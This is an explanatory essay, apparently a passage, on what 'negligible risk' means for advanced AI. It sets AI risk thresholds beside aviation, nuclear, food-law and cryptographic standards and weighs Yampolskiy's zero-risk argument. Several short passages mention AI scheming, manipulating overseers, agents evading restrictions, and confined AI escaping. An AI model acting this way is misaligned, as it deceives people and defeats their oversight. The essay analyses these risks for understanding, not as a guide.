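# What Counts as Negligible Risk for Advanced AI

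## What a claim of negligible risk says

A negligible risk is a chance of harm so small that people can leave it out of their decisions. Safety regulators use the term for hazards such as lightning, and cryptographers define it mathematically for attacks that almost never succeed. In arguments about advanced AI, the term appears alongside "safe", "tolerable" and "acceptable". Two people who agree that a system should carry only an acceptable risk may be thinking of probabilities that differ by a factor of a million.

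Published figures do differ that much. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, allows a probability of about 1 in a billion per flight hour for a catastrophic failure in its guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024). *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by a group of AI forecasters called the AI Futures Project, suggests a law requiring each AI company to keep its risk of an existential catastrophe below 1% per month. In such a catastrophe, humanity permanently loses control of its future and may die out. The group offers the 1% figure as an example, compares it with the aviation limit, and calls it "enormously high".

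The aviation and AI figures differ by a factor of ten million, but that ratio means very little. The aviation figure covers one kind of failure in an hour of flight, while the AI figure covers everything a company does in a calendar month.

### The parts of a risk claim

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), a founding paper of modern risk analysis, defined risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which at the time also licensed nuclear plants, included exposure in its definition. In *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), HSE defined a risk as the probability of a specified event "in a specified period or as the result of a specified situation". A complete claim therefore needs a probability, an event, a severity, a unit of exposure, a population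 and the evidence on which the probability is conditional.

Someone might claim, based on the developer's tests, that as long as an AI model's safeguards stay in place, the chance of its being used in an attack that kills at least 1,000 people anywhere in the world is below 1 in a million per year. Without "per year", a reader might think the figure applies to each query. If the service answers a billion queries a day, a chance of 1 in a million per query would mean an average of a thousand such attacks a day, whereas the original claim meant fewer than one every million years.

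An AI takeover is hard to define as a single event because, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges, it would probably come in many steps, with no obvious point at which it becomes irreversible. The definition could use an early marker, such as a company's chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's own data center, or a late one, such as a billion deaths. The probability assigned to the same month of a company's work could differ greatly between those two definitions, so an assessor who reported only "takeover risk" would leave the reader to guess which one was meant.

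The word "catastrophic" can describe harms of very different severity. The FAA uses it for a failure that causes two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane, while the catastrophe in the AI proposal could kill everyone.

A claim of negligible risk can refer to individual risk, the probability that a given person dies from the hazard, or to societal risk, the frequency of accidents that kill at least a given number of people. Suppose two chemical plants each have 10,000 neighbors, and each neighbor has a 1 in a million chance per year of dying because of the plant. At one plant, small leaks kill a neighbor about once a century. The other does no harm except for an explosion once in a million years that kills all 10,000. The plants pose the same individual risk but very different societal risks.

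Claims can also go wrong by counting too few sources of danger. HSE pointed out that any reactor in a national program could cause a major accident, so what matters is the program's total risk. Its 1988 guidance had judged one considerable accident in 10,000 years, across a whole program, to be just tolerable. Divided equally among 20 reactors, that is 1 in 200,000 per year for each. The AI proposal instead sets its 1% limit for one company, and the AI Futures Project assumes there are three.

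Evidence is the part people most often leave out. HSE estimated that a British man's chance of dying within a year was roughly 1 in 1,100 at age 20 and 1 in 65 at age 60. Knowing the man's age changes the estimate by a factor of 17. *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* says that risk depends on what people do, what they know and what they don't know. Engineers account for this in their claims. The FAA wants convincing evidence that an airplane will not have a catastrophic failure if it is built to the approved design and flown and maintained by the approved procedures. It also expects applicants to justify their assumptions and data. The corresponding condition in the imaginary AI claim is "as long as its safeguards stay in place". If a thief copies the model and removes them, the 1 in a million estimate no longer applies.

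### Adding up exposure

Suppose that each exposure has a probability p of bringing about the event, given that it has not happened so far. The chance of getting through one exposure is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one event is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

When np is small, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is very nearly np, because the next term in the expansion, n(n − 1)p²/2, is much smaller. For twelve exposures at 1%, the exact formula gives 11.4% and np gives 12%. For a hundred exposures, np is a poor approximation, giving 100% when the exact figure is 63%. np is always an upper bound on the exact probability.

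The exact formula assumes that p stays the same however many exposures have already passed without harm. That assumption may not hold for software. If there is a 1% chance that a model contains a hidden flaw that would cause disaster the first time anyone used it, the total risk over a thousand deployments is still 1%, because a safe first use shows that the flaw is absent. Treating the 1% as a risk per deployment would wrongly put the total close to 100%, so the natural unit here is the model.

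For a continuous danger, analysts use a hazard rate, the probability of failure per unit of time given that none has happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of the AI proposal, adds these rates into a cumulative hazard H and converts it into a probability of failure with 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month gives H = 0.12 after a year, or a probability of about 11%. Compounding the risk month by month gives nearly the same answer.

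A company that used its full 1% allowance every month would run a risk of about 11% a year. Three such companies would together run a risk of about 30% a year if their risks were independent. An average month has about 730 hours, so a 1% monthly risk spread evenly is about 1.4 in 100,000 per hour, roughly 14,000 times the aviation figure.

Even this comparison makes aviation look a little safer than it is. The FAA's number applies to each failure condition on one aircraft, and fleets are large. If airplanes of one type fly a total of 10 million hours a year, a single failure condition that just meets the limit has about a 1% chance of occurring somewhere in the fleet each year. Comparing the company with the whole fleet lowers the ratio from 14,000 to about 11. The two standards are closer in frequency than they look, but they differ in severity because the aviation event destroys only one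 airplane.

A monthly limit can also reward delay that doesn't reduce risk, unless someone uses the time to make the next model less dangerous. Gan distinguishes the hazard of operating a model, which builds up over time, from the hazard of moving to a stronger one, which depends on how far capability advances and not on how fast. Suppose one advance carries a cumulative hazard of 0.12. It would break a ceiling of 1% a month if completed in six months but just meet it if spread over twelve. The chance of catastrophe from the advance is 11% either way, and the slower schedule adds six months of operating models that carry a hazard of their own.

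Cryptographers use powers of two because a secret key of k random bits has 2^k equally likely values, so a single guess is correct with probability 2^−k. Multiplying the exponent by 0.301 converts a power of two to a power of ten, so 2^−10 is about 10^−3.

| Power of two | Power of ten | In words | A figure of about this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^−10 | 9.8 × 10^−4 | 1 in a thousand | One guess at a 10-bit key |
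| 2^−20 | 9.5 × 10^−7 | 1 in a million | Yearly risk of death that British regulators call broadly acceptable |
| 2^−30 | 9.3 × 10^−10 | 1 in a billion | Aviation limit for a catastrophic failure, per flight hour |
| 2^−40 | 9.1 × 10^−13 | 1 in a trillion | One guess at a 40-bit key |
| 2^−128 | 2.9 × 10^−39 | 3 in 10^39 | One guess at a 128-bit key |

The AI proposal's 1% lies between 2^−6 and 2^−7. At the bottom of the table, the unit of exposure hardly matters. An attacker who made a billion guesses a second for a billion years would have less than a 1 in ten trillion chance of finding a 128-bit key.

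### Limits on risk and limits on capability

Most of the limits that AI companies have set for themselves contain no probability, so this arithmetic doesn't apply to them. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish two kinds of limit. A risk threshold sets a maximum likelihood for a harm of given severity. For example, it might limit how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance of criminals using it to cause a certain amount of economic damage. A capability threshold specifies an ability that requires additional safety measures once a model has it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the industry body of the large AI developers, gives the example of a system that provides clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Compute thresholds, which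 count the operations used in training, are an even cruder proxy, and Koessler and colleagues would use them only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

Risk depends on a model's capabilities, but also on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access to it and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies that set capability thresholds without estimating risk may unintentionally tolerate much more risk in one domain than in another. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework confusingly used the term "risk thresholds" for thresholds defined by what a model could do.

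A developer can derive a capability threshold from a limit on risk. It first decides how much risk is too much, then builds a risk model, which maps the routes from a capability to a harm. It sets the capability threshold at the level where the estimated risk would exceed the limit unless safeguards reduced it. Participants at a workshop that the UK AI Security Institute ran with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reported that this is difficult in practice. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, developers use a variety of approaches because of uncertainty about risk modelling.

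Setting a limit directly on risk addresses the harm itself, puts cyberattacks and pandemics on a common scale, and makes it harder for a company to decide after the fact that whatever risk it has found is fine. But such a limit is only useful if the risk estimates are reliable. The Frontier Model Forum cites the lack of historical data and the possibility of entirely new kinds of failure as obstacles to estimating risk, and Koessler and colleagues add that a numeric limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Some at the workshop were not persuaded by the argument that AI is too new, since the nuclear industry was also young when it began to discuss thresholds. As a compromise, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds. The 166 experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced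 AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold with separate purposes, and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone.

When a developer reports that a model is below its capability thresholds, the developer is saying that the model cannot do certain things, not that the risk is negligible. The remaining risk has to be estimated separately, and that estimate may not exist.

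### Tolerable, acceptable, negligible, zero

When people have no estimate of a risk, they describe it with adjectives. Paté-Cornell (2025), an engineer who works on risk analysis, observes that qualitative assessments generally end in words such as "small". These adjectives have settled meanings in safety regulation, and each commits the speaker to a different claim.

In HSE's usage, people tolerate a risk when they live with it to get some benefit, on the understanding that someone is controlling it properly and will keep reviewing it and reducing it where possible. An acceptable risk is one that people are prepared to take more or less as it is. HSE suggested about 1 in a million per year as a broadly acceptable chance of dying from a particular cause, but added that this is "not altogether negligible", since it is about the same as the risk of electrocution at home. Its example of a negligible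 risk was death by lightning, at 1 in 10 million per year, against which people take a few simple precautions but otherwise don't change what they do. Koessler and colleagues reproduce a diagram that also puts a negligible band below the acceptable one, with marks at 1 in 10,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per year.

The difference in the burden of justification matters more than the factor of ten. Someone who calls a risk tolerable has to point to the benefit, the controls and the effort to reduce it further, while someone who calls it negligible is saying that nobody needs to justify it. The proposed 1% per month could be at most tolerable in these terms, and the AI Futures Project defends it that way, as an improvement on the larger risk of developing AI at full speed. Writers on AI often use the terms more loosely. For example, Koessler and colleagues describe a risk threshold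 as a limit on "acceptable" risk, which has to also include what HSE would call tolerable.

Zero differs in kind from the other three because the compounding formula gives zero for any number of exposures when p = 0. For any fixed p above zero, however small, the result approaches certainty as the number of exposures grows. HSE held that there is no such thing as "nil risk", and that a remote risk "could just turn up". Its example was a 1 in 10 million chance of death by lightning, which comes to five or six deaths a year across the roughly 57 million people who lived in Britain in 1992.

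## Certainty as the standard for safety

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks a sufficiently advanced AI is unsafe unless its chance of causing an existential catastrophe is zero. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he concluded that people can at best build "safer AI", and that for existential harms "there is no such thing as partial safety". He makes the same case at greater length in his 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. His argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at everything, and especially AI that rewrites itself. He agrees that people can fully verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe, and he favors narrow tools, such as models that only predict how proteins fold.

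In interviews, Yampolskiy compares a controlled superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He told the podcast Triggernometry (2026) that the system would have to make no mistakes, whatever changes people made to it, because one mistake "could be the last one". In September he told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that a pause in development is not enough and that the ban on superintelligence must be permanent. His earlier proposal, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* (2024), was a pause until developers have certain safety capabilities, which would become a permanent ban only if those capabilities proved impossible.

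Journalists often quote Roman Yampolskiy's estimate that AI has a 99% or greater chance of causing human extinction. He told The Great Simplification that the number expresses the impossibility of control, much as a physicist would give zero odds for a perpetual motion machine. He did not calculate it from error rates. In Digital Disruption's *Roman Yampolskiy*, the host asked why he doesn't say 100%. He answered that his argument might contain a mistake and that people might decide to build only narrow tools.

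In much of his work, Yampolskiy argues that people cannot fully explain, predict or verify what a superintelligence will do. If he is right, nobody can be certain that such a system is safe, but it does not follow that the system will cause a catastrophe. Similarly, nobody can prove that a particular employee will never steal, yet many employees never do. Yampolskiy makes this comparison himself, and replies that humans have roughly equal power and can restrain one another, but could not restrain something far more intelligent. This imbalance would make a failure worse, but not certain. His argument that failure is certain relies on there being repeated chances for it to happen.

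### From rare errors to certain failure

An advanced AI makes an enormous number of decisions. Each has some chance of going wrong, and some errors are irreversible. Yampolskiy concludes that an irreversible error is bound to happen if the AI runs for long enough.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break his podcast arguments into premises and found one he had left unstated: nobody has ever kept a complex software system free of bugs indefinitely. Reported bug rates support this premise. According to *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025), ordinary professional code has about 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines, and NASA spends about $30 million a year on one 400,000-line application to get the rate down to 0.01. Even that spending would leave about four bugs, compared with 6,000 to 20,000 at the ordinary rate.

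Suppose an AI makes a billion decisions a day and gets one in a billion wrong. It makes one error a day on average. The chance of at least one error on the first day is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

and by the end of a week it is 99.9%. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, works a similar example with 1,000 decisions a second and gets a catastrophe every 11.6 days. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yampolskiy imagined a billion decisions a second for a hundred years, which is about 3 × 10¹⁸ decisions. For a 99% chance of finishing the century without an error, the error rate would have to be below about 3 in 10²¹.

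These calculations assume that errors are independent of one another, that their rate never changes and that every one of them is fatal.

Errors in software are rarely independent. Suppose that an unusual condition makes the AI err a thousand times on one day in a thousand, and that it makes no errors on other days. The average is still one error per billion decisions, but the chance of getting through 100 days without an error rises from practically nothing to 90%. Dependence can also increase the risk. Three safety checks that each miss one dangerous action in a thousand would together miss only one in a billion if they failed independently. If all three run on copies of the same model and share a blind spot, they could together miss one in a thousand.

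Most errors are also harmless. Fridman made this objection, and Yampolskiy replied that the damage from a failure is proportional to what the system is capable of. That is plausible for the worst failure, but the typical failure may do much less damage. If one error in a million caused a catastrophe, the AI that makes one error a day would cause one about every 2,700 years. Its chance of causing one in the first century would be 3.6%, which is far from certain but still much too high for most people to consider safe.

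An average error rate like "one in a million" is no help if the AI chooses its errors. A scheming AI, one that pretends to cooperate while it pursues other goals, could behave well until a failure would do the most damage. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines a safety argument for an AI trained through debates that humans judge. It considers the possibility of scheming and assumes that every error has the worst possible outcome, but still accepts a nonzero error rate. The paper argues that in its setting, where the AI writes research papers, a small number of bad actions cannot do unacceptable harm, and that continued training keeps the number small.

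That works only where the stakes are low, and Yampolskiy doubts that anyone can keep a superintelligence there. He told The Great Simplification that confining a system gains time, but that people have to look at its outputs to study it, and it can use those outputs to manipulate them. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who is much more optimistic, expects people to develop countermeasures as each new threat appears. Koçak and colleagues found that both men regard human extinction as unacceptable but disagree about forecasts and causes, such as how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. They disagree mainly about how dangerous the technology is, and much less about how much danger to accept.

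### When the hazard rate falls

The assumption of a constant rate matters most, because without it failure need not be certain even over an infinite future. Let p_t be the probability of catastrophe in year t, given that none has happened before. The probability of surviving for ever is the product

S = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If every p_t is the same positive number, S is zero. In general, ln S is the sum of the terms ln(1 − p_t), and each term is close to −p_t when p_t is small. So if no single year is certain to be fatal, S is above zero when the yearly risks add up to a finite total, and zero when their total grows without limit. S is always at least 1 minus that total.

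With a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the yearly risks add up to 2% (1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + …), and the chance of surviving forever is about 98%.

| Risk per year | Survive 100 years | Survive 10,000 years | Survive for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 37% | Effectively 0 | 0 |
| 1%, halving every year | 98% | 98% | 98% |
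| 1%, halving until it reaches 1 in a million, then constant | 98% | 97% | 0 |
| 1% in year 1, 1/2% in year 2, 1/3% in year 3, and so on | 95% | 91% | 0 |
| Either 0 or 2%, constant, with equal chances of each | 57% | 50% | 50% |

A risk that shrinks toward zero can still add up to certain catastrophe if it shrinks too slowly. If the risk in year t is 1% divided by t, the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit, but so slowly that the chance of survival does not drop to 50% for about 10³⁰ years. Yampolskiy's conclusion that failure is certain "in time" would be true of that system, but it would give nobody a reason to avoid the system.

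The last row describes ignorance about a system that never changes. An assessor who thinks the system is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to have a 2% yearly risk will put the first year's risk at 1%. Each safe year is evidence that the system is the safe kind, so the assessor's estimate falls even though the system has not become safer. The assessor puts the chance of eventual catastrophe at 50% at the start, and still at about 12% after 100 safe years.

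The actual rate will fall only if something changes. Developers could find and fix flaws faster than they introduce new ones. Defenses against rogue or misused AI could improve, perhaps with help from AI. If much of the hazard comes from developers moving to stronger AI models, as in Gan's economic model, the rate would also fall once they stopped.

Yampolskiy expects the opposite. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people can keep up with attacks for a while, but the gap in intelligence eventually becomes too large. He also said that ten times more computing power improves performance, but ten times more money does not make a system ten times safer. A system that keeps rewriting its own code could introduce new flaws indefinitely. If each year's version had a new 1% chance of causing disaster, the first row of the table would apply, however carefully engineers had fixed the old versions.

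Engineers usually reduce failure rates by learning from failures. Airlines became safer partly because investigators studied crashes, but nobody could study a catastrophe that killed everyone. For AI, people have to learn from weaker systems and near misses, which they can do only if they notice them. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that thousands of AI agents had worked together for four months to get around their restrictions before anyone detected it. Whether the hazard rate will stay constant or fall is therefore an empirical question that the arithmetic cannot settle.

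Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, point out that if failure is certain, safety measures can do harm. Their example is a rock climber who is sure to fall. Without chalk on her hands, she falls from about four feet. With chalk, she climbs higher and falls from a height that could kill her. Similarly, a safety measure that only postponed an AI's failure could let the AI become more powerful before it failed. This reasoning depends on failure being certain, but if safety measures can reduce the hazard fast enough, the AI may never fail.

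### Infinite severity

The size of the loss can also lead people to demand certainty, even if the risk is taken only once. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023) write that with stakes this high "it is not acceptable to have only probabilistic confidence" in human control of AI. They count the loss of future generations over billions or even trillions of years. They also appeal to the precautionary principle, which requires companies to show that a product is safe before they release it.

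They don't call the loss infinite, but the demand for certainty needs something close to that. Any finite loss becomes small when multiplied by a small enough probability. Yao, for instance, proves that the tolerable error rate approaches zero as an AI's potential damage grows without limit. For any particular amount of damage, however large, the tolerable rate in that proof can still be above zero. An infinite loss behaves differently. If an option brings a finite benefit B and has a probability p of an infinite loss, its expected value is

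(1 − p)B − p × ∞ = −∞

for every p above zero. Nothing on the benefit side can make up for it, and no safeguard helps unless it brings p all the way down to zero.

No option can meet this standard, because every option has a p above zero. Humanity could die out in a world without advanced AI, from an asteroid, a volcanic eruption, a pandemic or a nuclear war. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humans have already survived to argue that the risk from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues more generally in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing.

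A ban on superintelligence would not bring the probability to zero either. Each year there would be some chance that somebody broke it, and Yampolskiy told the Lex Fridman Podcast that regulation will not help once people can train such a system on a desktop computer. If that yearly chance never fell, the risk would compound until the ban failed, just as it does for AI control. Narrow AI also carries risk. Yampolskiy acknowledged to Digital Disruption that sufficiently advanced narrow systems tend to become more general, or that people could quickly repurpose them, but he still called them a much better path. Comparing the two risks this way is sensible, but a rule that rejected every nonzero risk would not allow it.

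Someone who believes in an infinite loss can repair the argument by choosing whichever option has the lowest probability of extinction and ignoring everything else. Under this rule, a 1% risk is at least better than a 50% risk. But the rule no longer requires certainty, and building a superintelligence would be the right choice if it lowered the total risk of extinction even slightly. The rule would also require people to give up any benefit, such as a cure for every disease, to reduce the probability by one part in a trillion, which few people would accept.

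### Strict standards that stop short of certainty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is about as pessimistic as Yampolskiy but does not ask for certainty, though people often treat their views as the same. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, provided that it carried out a "pivotal" task, meaning one that would prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He thinks that current methods will miss even this target. He sets the bar this low because he expects everyone to die otherwise, so he would consider even those odds a large improvement.

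Yudkowsky also rejects the claim that the problem has no solution. According to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he expects that people could work out how to align a superintelligence (make it pursue the goals they intend) if they had unlimited time and retries, but he fears they will have neither. Yampolskiy thinks more time would not help.

MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) take a position between a 50% bar and a demand for proof. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry and others take stringent measures against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. They want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, until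 researchers have solved the critical problems of alignment. Yampolskiy also wants a halt, but one that no research result could end. Strong evidence that the risk had fallen to 1 in a billion might satisfy Scher and colleagues but would not satisfy him.

Safety engineers have never required certainty. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Engineers must show that the risk is low enough, and in Britain also "as low as reasonably practicable". They must also keep checking for as long as the system is in use.

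### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses "guaranteed" to mean something more limited than certainty. It proposes a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee is quantitative and can be an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome.

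On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yampolskiy praised the paper but said that verification could never reach 100%, only 99.9%. He had proposed formal proofs of AI safety himself in 2011 and later decided that they would not be enough. His objection is correct, but Dalrymple and colleagues do not claim that verification can reach 100%.

Suppose engineers prove that an AI running a biology laboratory has less than a 1 in a billion chance per year of releasing any pathogen on a list. Their world model covers the doors, air filters and robot arms. The proof doesn't cover pathogens missing from the list, or the AI persuading a technician to carry out a vial if the model assumes technicians always follow the rules. If the specification prohibits only physical releases, the AI could publish a recipe for a pathogen and still comply. The proof also depends on the sensors and computer chips working as modeled.

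Gaps of this kind have caused failures in practice. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three systems whose designers had proved them correct. They traced the bugs to false assumptions about what the proofs relied on, such as the surrounding software, the specifications and the verification tools. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) anticipates the same problem for AI. It distinguishes theory failure, in which the idea of what would make the AI safe is flawed, from implementation failure, in which a coding error or hardware glitch spoils a sound idea.

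Yampolskiy also describes an infinite regress in which the software that verifies an AI must itself be verified, so people would need a safe AI before they could check another one of equal complexity. This objection is weaker, because checking a proof is far easier than finding it. Even when a very complex AI wrote the proof, the checker can be a small program that people inspect line by line. The checker could still contain an error, but the regress ends at something much simpler than the AI. Finding out whether the world model leaves out something dangerous is harder, because no proof inside the model can settle that. Even when a proof gives a very small number for the risk, the total risk therefore also includes the chance that the safety argument itself is wrong.

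### A zero-risk rule in American food law

The United States has tried a zero-risk rule for chemicals in food. The Delaney clause, part of the Food Additives Amendment of 1958, says that no additive counts as safe if it is "found to induce cancer" in humans or animals. The clause has no exception for small doses or low risks. Congress passed a similar clause for color additives in 1960.

Even the Delaney clause never required certainty that food was safe. It applies only after someone has found that an additive causes cancer. For other additives, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a reasonable certainty of no harm, and it states in its regulations that nobody can establish complete harmlessness. The FDA also read the clause narrowly, approving some additives containing traces of a cancer-causing impurity if the additives as a whole had not caused cancer in tests. A federal appeals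 court upheld that approach in *Scott v. FDA* (1984).

In the 1980s the FDA tried to make an exception to the Delaney Clause for trivial risks. It had found that two dyes used in cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, caused cancer in animals. It estimated users' lifetime cancer risk at no more than 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red, and approved both. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court agreed that the risks were trivial but ruled against the agency, because Congress had written no such exception into the clause.

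The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could weigh risks against benefits for pesticide residues on raw crops, but the Delaney clause applied to residues that became concentrated in processed food. So the same pesticide could be legal on fresh tomatoes and illegal in tomato paste. In *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987), the National Research Council, which advises the federal government, warned that the rule could keep out a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while farmers kept using an older, more dangerous one. The EPA tried to allow four pesticides in processed food because it considered their risks negligible, but another appeals court stopped it in *Les v. Reilly* (1992).

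Congress then passed the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney clause and set one standard for raw and processed food, a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from total exposure. For cancer, the House committee's report tied this standard to a lifetime risk of about 1 in a million, estimated on cautious assumptions. Congress left the clause in place for dyes and other additives. A zero-risk rule is easier to accept when people lose little by giving up what it bans, and shoppers can do without a dye more easily than farmers can do without pesticides. Yampolskiy makes a similar claim about superintelligence, that narrow AI could deliver most of its benefits. His case for a ban depends more on this claim than on the claim that every nonzero risk is intolerable.

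The clause still binds the FDA. In January 2025 the agency withdrew its approval of Red No. 3 in food and medicines taken by mouth, after advocacy groups petitioned it to apply the clause. Two studies had found cancer in male rats that ate large amounts of the dye. The FDA said the dye causes cancer in rats through a hormonal process that does not occur in humans, and that the evidence did not show a danger to people who eat it. It banned the dye anyway, and gave food companies until January 2027 and drug companies until January 2028 to remove it.

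## Negligible probability in the theory of cryptography

Cryptography has an achievable zero-risk standard, which Claude Shannon defined in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) and called perfect secrecy. A cipher has perfect secrecy if seeing a ciphertext (an encrypted message) doesn't change the probability that an interceptor assigns to each possible message, however much time and computing power they have.

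Suppose two officers secretly toss a coin in advance. If it lands heads, one of them will later send 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no". If it lands tails, they reverse the code. An enemy who intercepts a 1 doesn't know how the coin landed, so "yes" and "no" are exactly as likely as before. The officers need a new toss for every message, because two messages sent with the same toss would reveal whether the two answers were the same.

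Perfect secrecy always requires fresh key material. After the enemy intercepts a ciphertext, every message must still be possible, so for each message there must be some key that turns it into that ciphertext. The same key can't turn two messages into the same ciphertext, because the recipient could not tell which one the sender meant. There must therefore be at least as many keys as messages. There are 2^n possible messages of n bits, so the key needs at least n bits. Sending a gigabyte in perfect secrecy takes a gigabyte of key, which both sides must share beforehand and use only once. Shannon thought this might suit correspondence between "the highest levels of command" but would be a disadvantage for anyone with a lot to send.

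### Giving up perfection

A 128-bit key can protect gigabytes of messages. Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell explain in their textbook, *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, that this requires two concessions. An attacker with unlimited time could try every key until one produced a readable message, so the cipher can be secure only against attackers with limited computing power. An attacker with almost no time could still guess the key correctly, so the definition of security must allow a small chance of failure.

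As early as 1955, the mathematician John Nash suggested to the US National Security Agency that it classify ciphers by how fast an attacker's work to find the key grows as the key gets longer. The agency declassified his letters in 2012, as Rosulek recounts in the textbook chapter *Basing Cryptography on Intractable Computations*.

Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali turned the idea into a definition of secrecy called semantic security, first in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (1982) and then more fully in *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984). It requires that whatever an attacker with limited computing power can work out about a message from its ciphertext, they could have worked out almost as well without it. Suppose nine out of ten replies are "no". Someone who always guesses "no" is right 90% of the time without intercepting anything. Under semantic security, seeing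 the ciphertext raises that success rate to at most 90% plus a negligible amount. Perfect secrecy would keep it at exactly 90%. Cryptographers call the excess over guessing without the ciphertext the attacker's advantage.

Even this weaker standard ruled out some well-known systems. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message but only the recipient can decrypt it. The RSA system, as its inventors first described it, always turned the same message into the same ciphertext. An attacker who knew the message was either "yes" or "no" could encrypt both and see which result matched the intercepted ciphertext. Goldwasser and Micali avoided this by using randomness in the encryption, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts.

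Goldwasser and Micali's proof of security depends on an unproven assumption about a large number that is the product of two secret primes. They assumed that no efficient method can tell whether certain other numbers leave the same remainder as a perfect square when divided by it. An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could factor the large number and read the messages, so the leak is negligible only for attackers who cannot solve the underlying problem.

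### The definition

The security parameter, n, is a number that the designer can raise to make attacks harder. It is often the length of the key. An attack counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n^3. A function f(n), such as an attacker's advantage, is negligible if

for every c > 0 there is an N such that f(n) < 1/n^c for all n > N.

In symbols, the failure probability f(n) is negligible in the key length n if ∀c > 0 ∃N ∀n > N: f(n) < n^−c. If a skeptic names a power, say c = 50, the designer must give a key length N beyond which the failure probability is always below 1/n^50. The designer must be able to do this for every power, but N can be as large as the designer likes and can differ from one power to the next.

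Textbooks word this definition differently. *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* uses "every positive polynomial" instead of the powers n^c, and Rosulek requires that p(n)f(n) tend to zero for every polynomial p. The versions are equivalent. Any polynomial eventually stays below some power of n, and if f(n) is below 1/n^(c+1), then n^c × f(n) is below 1/n, which tends to zero.

Three functions show where the line falls (logarithms here are to base 2):

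- 2^−n is negligible. Multiplying it by n^c gives 2^(c log n − n), and n eventually outgrows c log n for any fixed c.
- n^(−log n) is negligible, although it shrinks much more slowly. It is below n^−c as soon as log n > c, so the designer can answer with N = 2^c.
- n^−100 is not negligible. If the skeptic names c = 101, the designer has no answer, because n^−100 is always at least as large as n^−101.

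A cipher faces many possible attackers, each with its own success function. Mihir Bellare's *A Note on Negligible Functions* (2002) distinguishes two senses in which a collection of such functions can be negligible. The collection is pointwise negligible if each function in it is negligible. It is uniformly negligible if each function in it eventually stays at or below a single negligible function δ. Bellare proved that the two are equivalent for any collection that can be put in a list, f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. The proof defines δ(n) as the largest value at n among the functions included so far. It starts with f₁ alone, adds f₂ once n is large enough for both functions to stay below n^−2, adds f₃ once all three stay below n^−3, and so on.

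Attack programs are finite strings, so they can be listed, and a single negligible function δ describes a cipher's security against all of them. The equivalence fails for the collection of all negligible functions, which is too large to list. No single δ bounds them all, because δ(n) + 2^−n is also negligible and always exceeds δ(n).

### Repeating an attack

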